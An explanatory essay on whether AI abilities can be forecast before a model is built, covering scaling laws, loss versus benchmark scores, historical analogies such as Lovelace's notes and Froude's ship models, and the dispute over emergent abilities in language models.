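# Forecasting AI abilities before they exist

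## What is being forecast, and from what

Forecasting AI abilities means predicting which tasks an AI system will be able to do before anyone has finished building and testing it. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and behind most software agents. Some forecasters fit curves to the results of small models and extend them to a large one. Others test a model during training, or extend the trend across models from recent years.

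Many people think forecasting AI abilities is hopeless, because no complete version of AI exists and so nobody can comprehend what it is capable of. In *Nobody Has a Bloody Clue Where AI Is Going*, the documentary producer Jonny Caplan (2026) expressed this pessimism about the next six months as much as the next twenty years. The way language models are made gives the objection a better basis than distrust of pundits. Engineers choose each part of a car for what it will do, so they can predict a good deal about the car from the drawings. Nobody writes a language model's abilities into it. Its developer sets up a training procedure, runs it, and then tests the model to find out what it can do. An explainer by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes these abilities as "discovered, not designed". If testing is the only way to find out what a model can do, it seems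 impossible to know its abilities before it exists.

People in the industry sometimes talk this way too. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he expected better models to have new abilities. He added that OpenAI did not know what those abilities would be and might not be testing for them, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

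### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the calculation.

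The model computes the probabilities with a very long formula, and the adjustable numbers in it are called parameters. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters, which start out random. A number called the seed determines their starting values, so two training runs can differ only in their seed. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of text and code. Trained models pick up facts such as "apples grow on trees", though, as CSET points out, no programmer enters them.

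This first and usually largest stage is called pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which can continue any text but has had no particular training in answering questions or following instructions. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run and test it like any other model, though it has had less training than the final version will have.

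People measure the size of a training run, called its scale, by the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the total computation. Computation is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) by 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used to train the most computation-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares parameters, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits what the others can do.

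Post-training is everything developers do to the parameters after pretraining. They may train the model further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning). They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as running the model's code to see whether it works.

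Developers then build the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers of AI agents add "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a plan. They can also let a model use more computation on each question by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Each of these additions can change which tasks the system completes without changing the model's parameters. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean bringing out an ability that a model already has, through a better prompt, some fine-tuning, tools or extra computation.

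### Loss, perplexity and task scores

There are two quite different ways to say how good a model is, and much of the difficulty of forecasting lies between them.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. It is the average, over all the tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one half, its loss is −ln(0.5), or about 0.693. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 in this example. A perplexity of 2 means that the model predicts as well as someone who always narrows the next token down to two equally likely candidates.

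Real models predict some tokens better than others. If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their individual losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303. The average loss is 1.034 and the perplexity is about 2.8, with the third token contributing roughly three quarters of the total loss. OpenAI put the log-perplexity of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, at about 0.91 on its main evaluation set, according to the Free Press Journal. That is a perplexity of about 2.5 if the logarithm is natural. The figure means little apart from that evaluation set, because another company's model that scored 0.91 on different text, split into tokens differently, could be much better or much worse.

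The other way is to set the model tasks and count successes. A benchmark is a standardised test of this kind, such as a fixed set of science questions or of faults in real software that the model has to repair. The result is a task score. For forecasting, an ability is a kind of task that a system can do at a stated success rate under stated conditions. "It can do arithmetic" is too vague to be right or wrong, so a forecaster needs a claim that can be checked, such as "It adds three-digit numbers correctly nine times in ten, at the first attempt and without a calculator." The conditions are included because the success rate might well change if the system had a calculator.

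A lower loss tends to go with higher task scores on average, but it can hide a large change on a single task. If one token in ten thousand of the held-out text is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.99, the model goes from mostly wrong to almost always right on sums. Yet the average loss falls by only about 0.0002, too little to notice on a chart. Ganguli and colleagues make the same point more generally. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change fast while overall performance changes smoothly, much as daily weather is harder to predict than seasonal averages. The dispute over "emergent" abilities, those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, arises from this difference between single tasks and the average.

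### What "no complete version" can mean

People who say that no complete version of AI exists may mean any of several things, and a forecaster has different evidence in each case.

A forecast may concern artificial general intelligence, a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as hypothetical in its glossary. There is no agreed design for it, so nobody can build a small version and measure it. Forecasters work from the record of existing systems and the judgement of people who know the field.

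The forecast may be about the next model in a series. For example, a company may have trained several models by much the same recipe and plan to train another with ten times the computation. That model does not exist in any form, but the smaller models do, and the company can train more of them at sizes chosen to show how the results change with scale.

Or they may mean a partly finished model, either a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining or a base model without its post-training and tools. People can test this model directly, but they have to predict how much the remaining work will add.

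*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes work on predicting, before a model is fully trained, whether it will memorise a particular passage of its training data. The researchers made these forecasts both from smaller, fully trained models and from early checkpoints of the target run, and worked out how to divide a fixed forecasting budget between model size and number of tokens.

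### Date, scale and identity

The objection also runs together different things that one might want to know about a future ability.

One thing to forecast is the date an ability will arrive. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes the method as choosing an indicator, estimating how fast it is changing, and solving for the day it crosses a threshold. If the best score on some test is 40 per cent and rises by 10 points a year, it reaches 80 per cent in four years. The forecast depends on everything that determines the 10 points, including how much companies spend, how many chips they can buy, what new training methods emerge, and whether the test changes during those four years.

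Forecasting the scale at which an ability appears is narrower than forecasting the date. Such a forecast is conditional: if a developer trains a model of this type with this much computation, it will solve half of these problems. CSET distinguishes the economic question of how large a model companies will train next year from the scientific question of what a model of a given size will be able to do. A forecaster can get the scale right and the date badly wrong because a company ran short of money. It is also possible to get the date right but the scale wrong, as when a better training method produces the ability with a tenth of the expected computation.

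Besides asking at what scale an ability will appear, forecasters can ask after how many steps it will appear in a single training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets a strict, useful standard for answering this second question. The forecaster must state in advance when the ability will appear and give a range of uncertainty. Someone then measures how much warning the method gave and how often it raised a false alarm on runs in which the ability never appeared. Finally, the forecaster freezes the method and tests it on new runs. Many published "predictions" would fail this standard because they are curves drawn through points that the researchers had already seen.

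Forecasts of when an ability will appear, or at what scale, both start with a named ability and a test for it, so they don't help with abilities that nobody has named. Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until a user happens to enter a prompt that requires them, and that even after training, a model's creators may be unaware of most of what it can do.

Admissions that AI abilities are hard to predict can be about different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, which is a claim about dates. Pachocki's remark is about which abilities might emerge that OpenAI has not thought of. Neither goes as far as Caplan's view that nobody has a clue about any of it, although either could easily be quoted in support of that view.

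### Who needs a forecast, and when

Developers need a forecast before they commit the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation for a leading training run costs about $500 million, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. A formula that predicts loss from scale (a scaling law) makes this investment less risky, which Ganguli and colleagues consider a main reason companies kept building larger models. Safety rules can also make forecasts necessary. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability needs safeguards before release, but one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, so testing only the finished model would be too late. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on an unreleased model, Astra, because of what it might be able to do in cyberattacks, as Axios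 reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company acted on this forecast about an unfinished model for more than three weeks. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

Regulators need to know a model's abilities before its release, and they usually have less information than the developer. Some rules already impose stricter requirements on models based on the computation used to train them. These rules rest on a forecast that more computation brings more dangerous abilities. The alternative is to wait for direct evidence, which can be slow. CSET gives the example of a trial by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that tested whether a language model helps people plan a biological attack. Teams with and without a model spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring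 plans. Designing and running the trial took almost a year from the release of GPT-4, which was in public use the whole time.

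## Whether a system must be complete before its abilities can be known

If people could learn a machine's abilities only by testing the finished machine, developers and regulators would have to wait for it. Several arguments from philosophy and computer science seem to imply that they must, whatever forecasting method they use. A nineteenth-century computer is a good first test case, because its admirers forecast its abilities in detail and its inventor never finished it.

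### The Analytical Engine

The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine as a mechanical calculator that would follow instructions on punched cards. He lectured on it in Turin in 1840. Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French, and Ada Lovelace translated it into English in 1843, adding extensive notes that she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage. Nobody fully built any of Babbage's machines in his lifetime, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*.

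Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, asked whether the Analytical Engine could carry out the whole of mathematical analysis. She conceded that nothing would satisfy every doubter except "the actual existence of the engine, and actual experience of its practical results", but she still answered from the design. The engine would add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers of any size, follow the rules for algebraic signs, substitute one formula for another, and change its procedure partway through if a specified condition arose. She could also say how it would differ from Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, also unfinished, which could only add and so could tabulate only a narrow class of functions.

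Her longest example was a program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in many parts of mathematics. She used an equation that gives each number from the ones before it:

0 = A<sub>0</sub> + A<sub>1</sub>B<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>3</sub>B<sub>3</sub> + … + B<sub>2n−1</sub>

The Bs are the Bernoulli numbers in her numbering, and the As depend only on *n*. When *n* is 1, A<sub>0</sub> is −1/6, so B<sub>1</sub> must be 1/6. When *n* is 2, A<sub>0</sub> is −3/10 and A<sub>1</sub> is 2. The equation becomes 0 = −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B<sub>3</sub>, so B<sub>3</sub> is −1/30. Lovelace wrote out the operations for computing B<sub>7</sub> and listed the columns of the engine that would supply and receive each number. She marked the group of operations that the engine would repeat for every further Bernoulli number, and the points where it would stop or go on depending on a result.

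Anyone can check such a program by hand. If the program is correct, an engine that meets its specification can compute Bernoulli numbers, and we can know this before anyone builds the engine. According to the preface of *Babbage's Calculating Engines*, an 1889 collection, Babbage thought that Menabrea's account and Lovelace's notes had completely settled the mathematical side. It was still uncertain whether anyone could make all the metal parts work together.

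Lovelace was more guarded about music. She wrote that the engine might compose elaborate pieces of any length if people could express the relations between musical notes in a form it could operate on. The engine was never completed, but later computers have composed many pieces of music. According to the University of Oklahoma's catalogue entry for the notes, she explained that the engine would have amounted to a programmable computer. In 1842 the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, had suggested that Babbage's calculating machine would be worthless to science even if Babbage completed it. Peel and Lovelace were both judging unfinished work, but Lovelace had gone through the design operation by operation.

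She also wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered several readings of this remark, including that a machine can never surprise anyone. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out what to expect or had done so in a hurry. He considered it a fallacy to assume that someone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

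Turing was surprised by what machines did even when they were complete, while Lovelace worked out much of what a machine could do without having a complete one. The difference was how far each had reasoned through the consequences of the design.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *La miseria del historicismo* (1972), the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, that no one can predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that no one can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because no one can know today what people will only know tomorrow. To support the claim about scientific knowledge, he referred to a longer proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it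 would get the answer only after the event. He held that the same was true of whole societies of predictors.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus's forecast of mass starvation. Malthus extended the trends in population and resources, but he could not know what people would later learn about growing food. Forecasts that extend today's trends in AI could be wrong for the same reason, since someone may invent a new training method.

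The second step is questionable, though. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper defines future knowledge as whatever we do not know now. It follows trivially that we do not know it now, but not that we can predict nothing about what people will come to accept. The article also mentions, but does not rely on, the looser reply that some people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to make a television set. For AI, the looser reply is probably more useful, because a forecaster can predict that a program will solve 60 out of 100 open problems without being able to solve any of them.

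Popper claimed less than his conclusion suggests. He accepted that social scientists can test their theories by predicting that certain events will happen under certain conditions, and objected to predicting events that the growth of knowledge might influence. "A model trained by this recipe, with ten times the computation, will score 80 per cent" is a prediction under stated conditions, and the recipe is already known. "Some company will have a model that scores 80 per cent by 2029" depends partly on what researchers discover before then. Popper's argument applies to this second prediction, but it doesn't show how large the error will be. If discoveries come at a steady rate, their combined effect could be fairly steady too, even though each one is a surprise.

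### Programs that someone has to run

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims that advanced AI is unpredictable and cites two related impossibility results from computer science.

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, such as printing the word "Paris", no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. A procedure that could do this for "Paris" could also be used to decide whether any given program eventually stops. One would suppress the program's output and add a last line that prints "Paris", so that the altered program prints "Paris" if and only if the original stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

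Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every possible program, but people often work out what particular programs will do. A language model is also more constrained than an arbitrary program, since it does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and any real test ends at some point. More importantly for this question, even someone with the complete code has no general procedure for deciding what it will do, so the theorem gives no reason to wait until a system is complete.

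A tester can estimate a model's success rate without knowing how it will answer any particular new question. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a large pool. Its success rate on the whole pool is then about 80 per cent, give or take 2.5 points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The estimate requires an existing model, and applying it to a larger one requires a further assumption about how the two are related.

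The other result, computational irreducibility, is closer to the objection. According to the physicist Stephen Wolfram, there is no shortcut for predicting the complex behaviour of some programs, so learning what happens at the thousandth step requires working through the 999 before it. If large language models are like this, nobody can predict a model's exact reply to a long question without running the model.

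A less exact prediction might still be possible. Yampolskiy quotes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state step by step according to a fixed rule. They found that some automata whose exact behavior can only be found by running every step are predictable at a coarser level. A simpler automaton can reproduce the large-scale pattern without the small-scale details. A score averaged over a thousand questions is similarly coarse, but any given average may not be predictable, and a smooth average over all text can hide a jump on one kind of task.

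### Predicting the result without the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. To know exactly what such a character would do, Vinge would have had to be that intelligent himself.

The Arbital reference page *Vingean uncertainty* applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, because if they could, they would have been able to play as well as it did. But they knew it would try to win, and the stronger they believed it was, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose 2008 essays Yampolskiy quotes, described this as a balance between unpredictable actions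 and predictable outcomes.

Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary opponent. Suppose you write down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make on every turn, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You know exactly as much about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you have a much better chance of beating RandomBlue. This is because a move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder when RandomBlue makes it, whereas Deep Blue has probably found something you missed. You therefore know more about the likely result than you could work out from your probabilities for each move.

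A forecaster can use chess ratings to predict results without knowing the moves. In the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>) per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. But ratings are calculated from games already played, so before Deep Blue existed, its programmers needed some other reason to think it would be strong. Vingean uncertainty does not provide that reason, and only answers the objection that a forecaster would have to know the moves.

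Yampolskiy turned Vinge's difficulty into a formal argument. A person who could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

This argument works as a proof only if the person predicts every decision without a machine's help. Someone who runs a copy of a chess program can predict its next move exactly without being good at chess, which is why Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to unaided predictions. Predicting some of the decisions isn't enough, since even a beginner can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen.

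Yampolskiy's conclusion is about specific actions. He states that it does not rule out better-than-random statistical analysis, though he thinks it limits how well such analysis can do, especially for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats both the proof and this concession. His examples include Deep Blue and the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose developers could not predict its moves but did predict that it would try to win.

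The serious worry in Yampolskiy's paper is about strategies nobody has imagined. He quotes the argument that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, because people in the twentieth knew things that nobody in the tenth had thought of. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can list everything a future system might do, so it applies to abilities that no test covers. It is a much weaker objection to a forecast about a test that someone has already written. Some limits may also hold for any system, however intelligent. One example from his sources is turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, which the known rules of chemistry seem to rule out.

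### Ships, bridges and small models

Engineers routinely predict what something will do before anyone builds it, often using a theory that links its structure to its performance. If a beam rests on supports at both ends and carries a weight in the middle, it sags by FL<sup>3</sup>/48EI, where F is the force, L the length, E the stiffness of the material and I a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. Doubling the length makes the beam sag eight times as far under the same weight. Lovelace made her case for the Analytical Engine in the same way. She knew what each operation would do and worked out what a sequence of them would produce.

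When the theory is too hard to apply, engineers can test a small model, but they need a rule for converting its results to full size. A full-size bridge may collapse even if its model stands. If a builder makes the model ten times as large in every direction, its weight increases a thousandfold but the cross-section of its supports increases only a hundredfold, so each square centimetre of support carries ten times the load.

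In the 1870s the naval engineer William Froude worked out how to make such conversions for ships. A moving ship spends much of its power making waves. A model makes waves of the same shape as the ship's if their speeds are proportional to the square roots of their lengths. For a 100-metre ship that will travel at 10 metres per second, a 4-metre model should travel at 2 metres per second. The model is 25 times shorter, so the ship's wave resistance is about 25<sup>3</sup>, or 15,625, times the model's. Friction between hull and water follows a different rule, so Froude estimated it separately. He checked his method by having another ship tow a real warship, HMS Greyhound, and measuring the pull.

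Even a good conversion rule can miss an effect that does not appear in the small model. A full-size propeller may turn fast enough for bubbles of vapour to form on its blades, which reduces its thrust. A small model in an ordinary tank may produce no bubbles, because the air pressure on the water has not been scaled down with the model. Engineers can reproduce the effect by lowering the pressure, but only if they know about it.

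Lovelace's method mostly doesn't work for language models. Developers know every arithmetic operation that the model will perform, much as she knew the engine's operations, but they do not write the equivalent of her cards. Training sets the parameters, and nobody can yet infer a future model's abilities from the training procedure. Small models are readily available, however, and scaling laws might serve as the conversion rule. An unfinished model's abilities may still be predictable, depending on whether AI has a theory like the beam formula or a rule like Froude's, and on which abilities scale as waves do rather than as bubbles do.

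## Choosing a measure: the dispute over emergent abilities

OpenAI's GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020, came in several sizes. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the version with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent. A forecaster with only the two smaller results would have seen a gain of about 6 points per doubling in size. Extending that trend gives about 32 per cent for the largest model, almost 50 points too low.

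It isn't clear what went wrong. The largest model may have acquired an ability that the smaller ones lacked altogether, in which case testing the smaller models more carefully would not have helped much. Or accuracy on individual digits may have risen steadily with model size, but the score hid this progress because it counted only completely correct sums. Researchers have argued about this since 2022 under the name "emergent abilities".

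### Abilities that small models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. Scores stay near the level of random guessing until the models reach a certain scale, then rise well above it.

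As CSET points out, the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper depends on both. Taken literally, the definition would include an ability that improved a little with each increase in model size, much as a professional basketball player gradually learned to do things he could not do at age five.

Wei and colleagues gathered published results from GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and several other model families. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples before a new question and the model's parameters stay fixed. Other tests used techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is asked to write out its reasoning. For these, the researchers looked for the scale at which the technique began to help. The table gives some of their examples.

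| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written-out working on 8-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Benefiting from chain-of-thought prompting on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
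| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

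Results on the Word in Context benchmark had already led to a wrong forecast, or at least a wrong diagnosis. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when it saw one solved example. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM without that change. Its 62-billion-parameter version did not clearly beat chance, but the 540-billion-parameter version did.

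The scales in the table depend on how each model was trained and prompted, as well as on the ability. Writing out the working began to help a fine-tuned LaMDA with eight-digit sums at about 1/3,500 of the computation that GPT-3 needed for shorter sums from examples alone. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM also beat chance on 14 tasks where larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had not, perhaps because Google had used better data. Wei and colleagues accepted that a better recipe could produce the same ability in a smaller model. Their examples are still evidence that a score can stay at chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise, but they don't establish how much computation each ability needs.

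### Scoring tasks for steady or abrupt improvement

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from researchers at many institutions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes two scores that the 2022 BIG-bench paper proposed for how a task's results changed with scale. "Linearity" measured steady improvement, and "breakthroughness" measured improvement that came abruptly at some scale. Identifying figures of speech, naming chemical elements and doing arithmetic with a modified rule scored high on breakthroughness. When the BIG-bench researchers switched to measures that gave partial credit, the abrupt leaps disappeared.

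A formula from the BIG-bench paper makes "abrupt" more precise. Line up the models from smallest to largest and calculate

(highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared differences between neighbouring models),

with a minus sign if the lowest result belongs to a larger model than the highest does. Berti and colleagues apply it to four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The range is 85 points and the differences are 5, 10 and 70, so the median squared difference is 100, its square root is 10, and the result is 8.5. Four models that improved by 10 points each time would get 3.

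The formula's result depends awkwardly on the number of models. Ten models that each score exactly 10 points above the last get 9, higher than the four-model family with the obvious jump. The result can also depend heavily on noise. If five models score 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 40 per cent, the result is 399, mostly because the formula divides by the tiny differences among models that can't do the task at all.

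Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-bench tasks by eye instead, and two of them had to agree on each task they labelled emergent. They found 25 tasks that emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, 42 that emerged only with PaLM, and another 45 on which no model beat chance. They considered these 45 prime candidates for future emergence. One was a set of Python programming challenges. By the time of Berti and colleagues' survey, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 93.7 per cent on a different test of code generation.

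A task's type did not help much in predicting whether performance on it would jump. Reasoning tasks were not especially likely to show jumps, and arithmetic tasks were less likely to than the early examples had suggested.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the reported jumps resulted from researchers' choice of measure. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, for example as (N/c)<sup>α</sup>, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting a token right is then p = e<sup>−loss</sup>, which rises smoothly. But if an answer is n tokens long and earns credit only when every token is right, the success rate is roughly p<sup>n</sup>.

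For an answer of ten tokens, the figures are as follows.

| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors from the average answer and raises the exact score by less than 3 points, while going from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two more and raises it by 32 points. Someone who tested the weakest model on 100 questions would most likely see it score zero and conclude that it could not do the task.

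The same calculation makes GPT-3's progress in addition look steadier. If the model gets each of a sum's three digits right or wrong independently, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent on whole sums correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent on single digits. The score on digits rose by 19 points per doubling in size between the two smaller models and by 13 points per doubling from there to the largest, so progress slowed a little. The gain on whole sums tripled, from 6 points per doubling to 19. A forecaster who extended the trend in digits would have predicted nearly perfect addition, which is also wrong but considerably closer than the 32 per cent predicted by extending the trend in whole sums.

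Both calculations assume that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not. A model that gets 90 per cent of tokens right could get 90 per cent of ten-token answers fully right if all its mistakes fell in the same tenth of the answers, but the formula would predict 35 per cent. A forecaster therefore has to measure how errors cluster, or at least check the formula against existing models.

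This can happen even when an answer does not have many parts. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. If the height of her jumps has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, she clears the hurdle about 2 per cent of the time when her average is 80 centimetres, 16 per cent at 90, 50 per cent at 100 and 84 per cent at 110. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the test measures the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ, and this probability can change quickly while Z changes slowly.

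Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too, because a model usually gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If successive models give the correct one of two options probabilities of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.52, they score 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and that probability, improves gradually from 0.36 to 0.27 to 0.23. The threshold explains a jump on one question, but a jump in the average over hundreds of questions also requires many of them to be close to the threshold at the same time, and the scoring rule alone gives no reason to expect that.

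The horizontal axis can mislead as well. Charts of scale usually use a logarithmic axis, on which going from 1 to 10 billion parameters takes up as much room as going from 10 to 100 billion. A score that rises by one point for every 2 billion parameters would be 0.5 at 1 billion, 5 at 10 billion and 50 at 100 billion, so its steady rise would look like a jump. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, answered this objection by redrawing the arithmetic results on a linear axis, where he still found a sharp rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defended the logarithmic axis, arguing that developers increase model sizes by multiples. He is probably right about the axis, because a forecast for the next model generally has to cover a multiple of the current size.

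### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, scores on the longer answers jumped. They then counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each of the same outputs (the "token edit distance"). On this measure the models improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance would. Accuracy also fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as p<sup>n</sup> implies.

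Berti and colleagues doubt that the jumps went away. They note that the charts with more test data have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look gentle. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues said their formula matched the results "qualitatively", without giving error bounds or a statistical test. The choice of axis seems irrelevant to whether the rise was predictable, since a tenfold increase can follow a formula exactly. The missing test of fit is a more serious problem. The gap between the two largest models, which have 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, is another, because a smooth curve through four points is weak evidence of what happens between them.

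Schaeffer and colleagues could not run most of the other models, so they analysed published BIG-bench results. By the BIG-bench formula, at most 5 of its 39 preferred measures showed possible emergence on any task. Only four measures appeared among the BIG-bench cases that Wei had identified by hand in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, and two of them, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of those cases. For LaMDA, they could also rescore some multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, and the jumps in performance disappeared. According to Berti and colleagues, this test covered three tasks, one of which had not really jumped under the original measure.

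The paper's best-known number, 92 per cent, is hard to interpret without a base rate. If BIG-bench had used those two measures for 92 per cent of all its tasks, the emergent tasks would be no different from the rest. BIG-bench scored many tasks in several ways, and the other measures mostly showed no jump, which is better evidence.

In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect by giving an image classifier credit only if it labelled several handwritten characters in a row correctly. These experiments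 show that a measure can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

The paper also warns that people had looked for jumps in so many places that some would appear by chance. BIG-bench alone offered at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper says about a million).

People have often stated the conclusion more strongly than the paper does. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". According to CSET, the US House Science Committee wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had debunked the 2022 paper. But Schaeffer and colleagues say in their limitations section that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. Wei and colleagues had themselves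 warned in 2022 that scoring by exact match could make a series of small improvements look like emergence.

### Whether partial credit measures the right thing

Wei replied that for many tasks, people want an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help show whether the model can add.

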